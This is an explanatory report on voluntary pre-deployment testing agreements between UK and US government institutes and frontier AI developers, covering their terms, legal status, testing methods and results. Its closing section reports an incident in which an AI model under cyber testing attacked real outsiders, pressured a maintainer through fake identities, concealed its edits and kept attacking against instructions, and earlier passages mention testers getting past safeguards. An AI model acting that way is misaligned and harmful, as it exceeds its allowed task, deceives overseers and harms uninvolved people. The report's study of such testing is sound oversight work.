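# Pre-deployment testing agreements between governments and frontier AI developers since 2024

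## Who tests frontier models for governments, and why before release?

Pre-deployment testing agreements are voluntary arrangements under which a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) lets a government body examine a new model before its public release. Two bodies have such agreements with leading companies: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small centre within the US Department of Commerce, which has changed its name twice and is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No law in either country requires companies to sign. The idea goes back to a summit in England in November 2023, and the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024.

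Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier model learns from a vast body of text and code, and its developer can find out how good it is at, for example, chemistry or breaking into computers only by testing it. Researchers call these tests evaluations. In a typical evaluation, testers give the model a series of tasks, such as finding a way into a practice network, and record how far it gets.

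### What release means

Release usually happens in stages. A developer's own staff first use a new model for programming and research. The developer may then open it to selected partners, and later to the public, through an app or a paid connection that other firms build into their products. In all these cases the model stays on computers that the developer controls. Some developers also publish the weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further to remove its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests.

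"Pre-deployment" in these agreements means before public release, which is not the same as before use. A model may have worked inside the company for weeks by the time an outside tester sees it. Some of the models that governments test are not on sale at all. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the agency that houses CAISI.)

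### Why look early?

Release is hard to undo. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can tighten the filters, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back what users have already obtained, such as a working attack on a hospital's network or a missing step in making a toxin. Once the weights are public, the developer loses even those remedies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with cars, which the US road safety agency crash-tests, publishing the results and setting national standards. If a fault emerges later, the carmaker can recall the cars, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, for example, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, but no finding can remove the copies from circulation.

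Governments also want advance notice of what new models can do. The foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the release of ChatGPT as "a Sputnik moment for humanity", an advance that had caught everyone by surprise. The new institute's mission, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute*, was therefore to "minimise surprise" from rapid progress in AI. A government that learns in March that a model due in April is good at finding holes in software can warn banks and power companies to patch theirs. NIST wants the agreements to give the US government a clear understanding of both what AI can do and where the country stands against its rivals.

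One reason for governments to test models is that a developer has an interest in releasing a model it has spent heavily on, and most of its staff have no access to secret government work on weapons. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government can take part. Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what it could do if someone bypassed them.

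These arguments are stronger for some models than for others. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct some mistakes after release, and a delay loses the company sales and keeps a better tool from its customers. How much these points matter depends on the possible harm. A week of poor legal advice from a model is unlikely to be a disaster, but help with a pathogen might cause one the first time it succeeds. Early tests also can't find every problem, because testers have limited time and many users will try things the testers didn't think of.

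### The Bletchley promise

Until late 2023, developers decided for themselves how to test their models and whom to tell. That began to change at the AI Safety Summit, which UK prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries, including the US, Japan and France, as participants. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China joined the summit's broader declaration but is not on the list.

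The participants agreed that governments have "a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs", according to a UK government press release (2023). The testing would take place before and after deployment and cover harms to national security, safety and society. Ministers presented this as a move away from leaving the judgement to companies alone. Governments said they would share results with one another "where relevant" and work towards common standards "in due course".

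This wording is loose, because a role in ensuring that tests happen is less than a right to run them. The document is also a chair's statement, which records what the participants agreed but does not legally bind them. Each government still had to build a body that could do the testing and then persuade developers to give it access.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK moved first when Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as the country's contribution to the testing plan. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the research and evaluations of the Frontier AI Taskforce, an existing government team, while the taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with DSIT. Looking for dangers was therefore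 separate from spreading the technology, though DSIT oversaw both.

techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, told its members in February 2024 that the institute was not a regulator and that developers would still decide whether to release their systems. The institute's evaluations were meant to give early warning of harm, not to certify that a system was safe. It would publish selected results but keep its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model for the test.

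On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The stated reason was a sharper focus on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

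The AI Security Institute says its mission today is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and to develop and test ways of reducing them. Unlike the earlier version, this one doesn't mention surprise. Under both versions, the institute's job is to find things out, and others are left to act on its findings.

### The American centre and its three names

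President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in the autumn of 2023 led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute. The government placed it inside NIST, which has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than a century, to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines. In August 2024 the institute signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are written statements of intent that courts normally cannot enforce. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

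On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. His statement, on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" and stresses what AI can do for the economy and national security. Carvao (2025) read the announcement as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", and found its language somewhat contradictory because the centre was to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. Lutnick had spoken more bluntly at an awards ceremony a week earlier, saying that people want a place that can tell them whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and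 Innovation*.

The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, for reasons that had little to do with testing. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The official reason, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), was that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, so the renaming does not change which systems the centre may look at.

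The US centre has five or six tasks, which serve somewhat different aims. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in government for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines foreign systems for hidden backdoors. In addition, it has instructions to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to help secure US dominance of international standards. The British institute's stated mission includes no such commercial role.

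Congress did not create the centre, so Lutnick was able to rename and redirect it in 2025 without a vote. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The same month Trump separately sought early access to models through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

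### Five grades of decision power

Neither body is a regulator, but a government without a licensing law may still influence a release. The scale below sets out five levels of influence, from weakest to strongest, with examples from medicines and aircraft.

| Grade | What the government can do | A familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | See the model and learn what it can do | Drug companies must report serious side effects to the regulator |
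| Advice | Recommend changes, which the developer may ignore | After a crash, US investigators recommend a design change that the aircraft maker is free to decline |
| Conditions | Require changes or limits on use | US regulators allow the acne drug isotretinoin only within a programme that guards against pregnancy |
| Delay | Hold the release back for a time | A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the US files its plans and must then wait 30 days |
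| Veto | Block the release | An airliner that fails certification cannot carry passengers |

The scale ranks arrangements by what they let a government require of a developer. If a developer can refuse a government's request and still release the model unchanged and on schedule without breaking a law or contract, the government's role is advisory at most, even if the company has often followed its advice. A government may also be able to put pressure on the developer through trade law or its own purchasing, but that power does not come from the testing agreement.

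How much influence a government needs over a model's release depends on why it tests the model early. If it wants time to warn hospitals and banks, information is enough. To keep a dangerous capability from the public, it must be able to set conditions on the release, delay it or veto it, unless the developer is willing to take advice. When the British and American institutes began work, their stated role was limited to advice. The British institute left release decisions to developers, and the American one offered feedback.

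| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies at Bletchley Park back external testing; the UK launches its AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Governments at a summit in Seoul agree to form a network of AI safety institutes |
| 29 August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
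| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick announces that the US institute will become CAISI |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on early access to advanced models |
| 25 June 2026 | A House committee advances a bill to put CAISI into law |
| 22 July 2026 | The Cabinet Office publishes details of UK AISI's move from DSIT |
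| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence"; CAISI is CAISSI by 12 October |
| 30 November 2026 | Downing Street publishes a letter from UK AISI to the prime minister |

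## What do the agreements commit each side to?

Developers have promised to give government testers access to their models, to work with the testers on research and to hear their feedback. Most of these agreements are secret. Outsiders know the American ones only from press releases and remarks by officials and executives. The UK government has published three memorandums of understanding (MoUs) with developers, but UK AISI was testing models before any of these MoUs existed, on terms that remain unpublished.

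### The American agreements of August 2024

According to NIST, the MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US AI Safety Institute a way to access major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute would give each company feedback and work with it on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.

Access "prior to" release could begin two months before or the day before. NIST did not explain which models count as major or who decides. A developer that improves a model already on sale might reasonably think it has nothing new to hand over, even if the update makes the model much better at hacking. The promise of access after release partly covers this case, because testers can return to a model as it changes.

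NIST kept the documents private because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Such an MoU could well describe unreleased products or how a company guards its weights, both of which would interest rivals. They would learn much less from a notice period or a rule about publishing results, so commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding those parts.

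OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had agreed to "pre-release testing of our future models" and that it was important for this to happen "at a national level". California's legislature was voting on its own AI safety bill that week.

### Renegotiation and new signatories

The agreements continued after the change of president in January 2025, but CAISI rewrote them. When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI programme of July 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The new versions must therefore date from between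 July 2025 and early May 2026.

Neither side has disclosed what changed, so the best available evidence is a comparison of NIST's two announcements. The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety, while the 2026 one was about national security and international competition. The 2026 announcement also mentioned testing in classified settings and testing models with reduced or removed safeguards, which the earlier one did not. These practices may not be new, since the 2024 MoUs could have allowed both. NIST also wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this does not show that they have committed to doing so.

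According to the 2026 announcement, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer may decline the testers' suggestions. NIST added that the agreements were written to be flexible enough for a quick response to advances in AI. Loose terms help testers when a model has a skill that nobody planned to test, but they also make it harder to show that a developer has broken its commitments.

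Microsoft described its agreement in slightly more detail. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that the two sides would test the company's frontier models, assess safeguards and help reduce "national security and large-scale public safety risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Testers need more than one version of a model to both assess its safeguards and measure what it can do without them.

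Meta was not on the list. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that the administration had been emailing the company to press for access, and that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to a security review (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). Meta answered, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (quoted in the headline of Hale, 2026). It is unclear whether Meta has signed since, because NIST's page about the centre does not list the signatories.

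Meta has taken part in two other federal schemes that are easy to confuse with a CAISI agreement. In August, White House officials invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to review a draft of the testing framework that Trump had ordered in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). In late September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The companies hire these auditors themselves, so signing the accord is different from giving CAISI a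 model for government testing.

Amazon's position is also uncertain. Its cloud business took part in the Bletchley discussion on testing, but Amazon is not among the five developers CAISI has named as partners. If Meta was the last holdout in June, either Amazon had agreed without an announcement or the Times did not count it as a major developer.

### British access and the published memorandums

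Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models", two of its staff wrote in December 2025 (Isaac and Larter, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). The company had therefore been providing models for two years before it signed a public MoU with the British government. The MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to existing partnerships with the institute. The testing may be based on private letters, confidentiality agreements or informal cooperation.

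The published MoUs are mainly about subjects other than testing. Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the earliest on 13 February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) deals with online public services, start-ups, supply chains and Anthropic's data on how people use its models. In the one paragraph on security, Anthropic and the department say they will "continue their research collaboration" through the institute to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems. The paragraph contains no promise of access to unreleased models.

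OpenAI's version, from July 2025, is more tentative. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to improve their understanding of security risks, which "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with UK AISI and setting up a programme to share technical information. Much of the rest concerns government use of AI and new data centres. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* found the plans nebulous and noted that the government was free to take a competing offer from Anthropic.

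Google DeepMind made the firmest promise on access. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company commits to giving UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchanging information with the institute about signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and new security risks. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, signed for the government, and Demis Hassabis signed for the company.

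"Priority" suggests that the institute will get models before somebody else, but the clause doesn't mention release. The same MoU promises British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as AlphaGenome, so the word does not by itself mean a test before launch. Read strictly, the clause would allow Google DeepMind to provide a model on the day it goes on sale. The company probably intends to provide models earlier than that, since it was already testing them with the institute.

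Isaac and Larter also described a new MoU with UK AISI "focused on foundational security and safety research". It is probably separate from the government's published text, because most of that text concerns public services and science. Under the new MoU, the company will share models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two will publish joint reports. They plan to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how models affect people's emotions, and how AI might affect the economy. This kind of access is for learning about AI in general, which can be valuable even if it doesn't show whether a particular model is ready for release.

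The table sets out what is known for each developer.

| Developer | Government side | Date | Is the text public? | Access promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | August 2024; updated by May 2026 | No | Major new models before and after release (2024 terms) |
| OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | August 2024; updated by May 2026 | No | Major new models before and after release (2024 terms) |
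| Google DeepMind | CAISI | May 2026 | No | Evaluation before and after release |
| Microsoft | CAISI | May 2026 | No | Evaluation before and after release |
| xAI | CAISI | May 2026 | No | Evaluation before and after release |
| Meta | CAISI | Not known to have signed | – | – |
| Anthropic | DSIT | February 2025 | Yes | None specified; research with UK AISI continues |
| OpenAI | DSIT | July 2025 | Yes | None specified; may share more technical information |
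| Google DeepMind | DSIT | December 2025 | Yes | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | UK AISI | December 2025 | Company summary only | Models, data and ideas for joint research |

### The agreement between the two governments

The British and American institutes also have an agreement with each other. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, signed it in April 2024, before the American institute had announced an agreement with any developer. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes planned at least one joint test on a model already available to the public. They also planned to share information about the abilities and risks of AI models, align their scientific methods and explore exchanging staff.

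The institutes chose a public model, which they could test without a developer's permission. No company is a party to the agreement, so it cannot oblige one to provide anything. But it can help the institutes learn more from the access that developers do give. If the institutes use similar tests, they can check each other's results, and a specialist in one country can help with a test in the other. The August 2024 plan for the two institutes to work together on feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI built on this cooperation.

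The US and UK governments promised to share "vital information", but they have not explained how they treat secrets that a developer has entrusted to only one of them. A developer might welcome not having to repeat a test but still object to a second government learning about its unreleased model. The partnership has continued under Trump and appears in a later, much broader technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, which also includes plans for automated laboratories, space research and AI exports.

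### What makes a memorandum non-binding

In a contract, each side gives or promises something in return for the other's promise, and both intend to be legally bound. Suppose OpenAI had contracted to deliver a model 30 days before release but delivered it only three days before. The government could ask a court for damages, or perhaps for an order requiring OpenAI to do what it had promised. Under a non-binding MoU, the government could complain or put pressure on the company in other ways, but it could not sue for breach.

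A judge may treat a document titled "memorandum of understanding" as a contract if its terms are definite and the parties meant to be bound. Drafters who want to prevent this usually add a sentence to rule it out, as the British drafters did. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts are both "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and the Google DeepMind text has nearly the same clause. The verbs in the Google DeepMind MoU are consistent with that clause. It repeatedly uses "will", "may" and "intends", while "shall", the traditional word for a legal duty, appears only in a paragraph about data protection, which the law requires anyway.

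"Without prejudice to any binding agreements" means that the MoU does not change other contracts between the two sides. A developer could therefore have a separate, enforceable contract with the government on how testers handle its models, and readers of the public MoU would not know. The partnerships are also separate from government purchasing. Google DeepMind hopes to sell its Gemini models to British departments, and its MoU provides that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for contracts.

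The legal position in the US is less certain because the clauses are not public. The spokesperson's reference to updated "MOUs" suggests that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements are still memoranda of understanding. NIST called the May 2026 documents "agreements" without specifying their legal type, but it describes the centre's agreements with developers in general as voluntary.

CAISI has also signed a more formal type of agreement, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Its partner in the March 2026 agreement is OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with data without exposing it. They will study how to evaluate AI while keeping the model, the data or the test questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Federal law has provided for CRADAs since 1986. Under a CRADA, a government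 laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how to a joint project, but not money, and the agreement settles who will own any inventions. The law also lets the agency keep commercially valuable results private for up to five years. An MoU has none of these ready-made rules, so it is quicker to sign but relies more on trust.

Non-binding terms have advantages for both sides. CAISI can add new kinds of tests without renegotiating a contract, and a developer is more likely to offer an early or unfinished model if a paperwork mistake cannot lead to a lawsuit. A contract would also need an exact definition of a "major new model", and a company's lawyers might then advise it to hand over only what met that definition. However, the government has no remedy under the agreement if a developer stops cooperating.

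The law protects confidentiality more firmly than it protects government access to models. A US federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime, even if the MoU doesn't mention confidentiality, and freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold confidential business information. English courts can protect information shared in confidence, with or without a contract. But a developer that withholds a model breaks no law by going back on its MoU.

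### Terms missing from the public record

Neither government has published a minimum notice period. This is probably the most important gap, because testers can attempt things in three weeks that they cannot in three days. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 belongs to a separate scheme, so it does not show how much time CAISI gets under its own agreements.

There is also no public sign that developers must wait for test results before releasing a model. Without such a duty, a developer can provide the model as promised and then release it while the testers are still working. A duty to wait that the government could enforce would move the agreements up to "delay" on the scale of decision power. A duty to fix what the testers found would put them at "conditions".

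The testers' right to publish is also unclear. UK AISI said at the start that it would publish selected results, but this was its own plan, and no public MoU gives it the right to publish over a developer's objection. Google DeepMind has promised joint reports, but these concern shared research. If a developer can block publication of a test result, the public will tend to hear about the tests that went well.

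The published texts contain no penalty for late or missing access, and little about how the arrangements end. Google DeepMind's MoU with the government lasts 36 months, until about December 2028, but has no clause on leaving early. The MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI have neither an end date nor an exit clause. None of the three is binding, so either side can presumably withdraw.

The unpublished American agreements may contain some of these terms. On the public evidence, though, they provide only for advice. CAISI sees the model and recommends improvements, and the developer decides how to respond. Google DeepMind's promise of access provides UK AISI only with information. The British MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI include plans for joint work on reducing risks, which could produce advice, but they do not guarantee the access needed to advise on a new model. Even the commitment to provide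 information is weaker than a drug company's duty to report side effects, because a developer that has signed an MoU can still decline to share its next model.

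## How does a pre-deployment test run, from access to report?

A pre-deployment test begins when a developer offers a model to the testers and ends with private feedback to the developer and sometimes a public report. The joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 is the easiest to follow because the two institutes published their methods as well as their results. UK AISI's tests of 2026 models used far harder tasks, and the institute changed how it works after one of those tests went wrong.

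### Getting access to the model

Since access is voluntary, the developer chooses when to approach the testers. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes "a limited period of pre-deployment access", which could mean a few days or several weeks.

The simplest access is through an ordinary interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and testers send it text and receive its replies, much as a paying customer would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside tests of frontier models have worked this way. An interface is enough to measure how many problems a model solves. But if the safeguards are on and the model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it.

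Testers therefore ask for versions with weaker safeguards. Developers often run released models with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. UK AISI can have the cyber classifiers switched off so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

A third kind of access is to the model's reasoning. Frontier models write working notes, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and customers usually see a summary at most. UK AISI had the full notes of every model it analysed for its autumn 2026 studies, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Testers can learn from these notes that a model held back from an attack only because it couldn't find a way to carry it out. But the notes may be incomplete or misleading, since the model being tested writes them.

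CAISI's agreements allow for classified settings as well. A weapons specialist can then put questions to a model that would give away secrets in an ordinary office. (The classified test that decides which models fall under Executive Order 14409 belongs to a separate scheme.)

CAISI gets much of this specialist help from the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the US government that the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. Its first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. CAISI convenes the group, and government evaluators regularly give feedback through it, according to NIST. In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, while the National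 Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. These specialists can judge whether a task that a model has solved would matter to a real attacker, and a measurement office would struggle to hire them itself.

### Running the tests

Testers concentrate on areas where a mistake could have severe consequences: hacking, biology and chemistry, the strength of the safeguards, and autonomy, meaning how far a model can get on a long task by itself. The o1 test covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The last is relevant to autonomy because a model that can improve other AI systems might speed up the whole field.

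US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 in five steps. Staff first tried the tests on a small set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected these faults and ran the full set. Some problems remained, so they returned to the practice tasks and fixed more faults. Then they ran everything again and wrote up the findings.

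The early version of o1 often made mistakes when it used software tools or formatted its answers, so the staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Without these repairs, a model able to break into a practice machine would fail if it garbled the command, and testers might conclude that it lacked the skill.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran on an isolated computer. The software then added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. The institutes also used question-and-answer tests, mostly graded by another model and then checked by a person.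 In addition, they had scientists watch o1 at work.

To test hacking ability, the American testers used 40 puzzles from public "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants win by finding a piece of hidden text on a computer system. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score, Pass@10, was the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure is generous, because a model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of succeeding at least once. But it suits hacking, since an attacker can usually see at once whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying.

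Testers compare each score with those of models already on sale. If a new model is no better at hacking than one that anybody can use, its release probably adds little danger. Testers also compare the model's scores with human performance. The competitions recorded how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle, from under ten minutes to many hours. Experts sorted the British tasks by the level of skill they required, such as "technical non-expert" and "cybersecurity apprentice".

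### What the 2024 tests found

The first joint test was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their findings four weeks later. The American testers measured a 32.5% success rate on public hacking puzzles, and the British testers found that the model solved 36% of their apprentice-level tasks. The best comparison models scored 35% and 29% respectively. Both institutes also tested the model's safeguards and got past the version they tried. In most cases, the Americans did so with publicly known tricks for making a model answer forbidden questions.

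OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. The table shows the main results alongside the highest score from the comparison models, which included the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking puzzles, ten attempts each | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% or 36% | 46% |
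| US: improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The apprentice row has two figures for o1 because the institutes' technical report gives 46% and NIST's overview gives 36%. On either figure, o1 did no better than the best model already available. In biology, the American testers found o1 roughly as good as the best comparison models on multiple-choice questions, and better when they gave it specialist software, particularly for DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

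The clearest advance was in hacking, where o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that no other model had solved. Even there the evidence was thin, because o1's ten-point lead was not much larger than the standard error of its 45% score, about eight percentage points. The institutes' formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of one less than the number of tasks, which here gives √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39).

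US AISI and UK AISI also warned that they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might get better performance from the model. The version of o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. They told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release.

### Feedback and publication

OpenAI received the findings before it released o1, but they became public only on 18 December, 13 days after the launch. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and known risks. In the card for o1, OpenAI acknowledged the two institutes' evaluations but said they were "not included in this report".

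OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a section on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Another section covers the institute's work on how easily an overseer can monitor the model. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September.

Neither government has published a rule on who approves the wording. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. An institute that publishes under its own name has more freedom than one whose results appear only in a company's system card, but it still needs the developer to provide the next model.

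One set of terms for handling results is partly public. After an incident in July 2026 involving an Anthropic model, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete records of what the model had done, and that a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details. The two organisations discussed their findings but published separate reports on the same day in October, so readers could check one account against the other.

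American publication has since halted, so the detailed results for 2026 models come from UK AISI.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network on which models practise hacking) with an older one. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Staff turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would.

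In ten of the runs, models went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It then created fake identities and used them to press the person in charge to accept the change. After someone publicly questioned the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and some of those agents found and reused its accounts.

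The person in charge recognised the code as malicious and refused it. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of lasting harm to anyone.

The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it had not broken out of a sealed environment. AISI concluded that several of its own choices had contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary before, and no system monitored the runs live. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. But the faulty prompt did not fully explain the misbehaviour, because Mythos 5 misbehaved even in some runs where it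 had the instructions it needed.

During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To check whether it understood that its target was a real person, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the case with a simulated internet and edited the summary of past work that the model relied on. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

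The researchers describe this as "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 accepted weak arguments that the target was fake, and those arguments always favoured carrying on. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that an AI was running the project. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's training put too much weight on completing tasks, but they could not confirm this without knowing how the company had trained the model.

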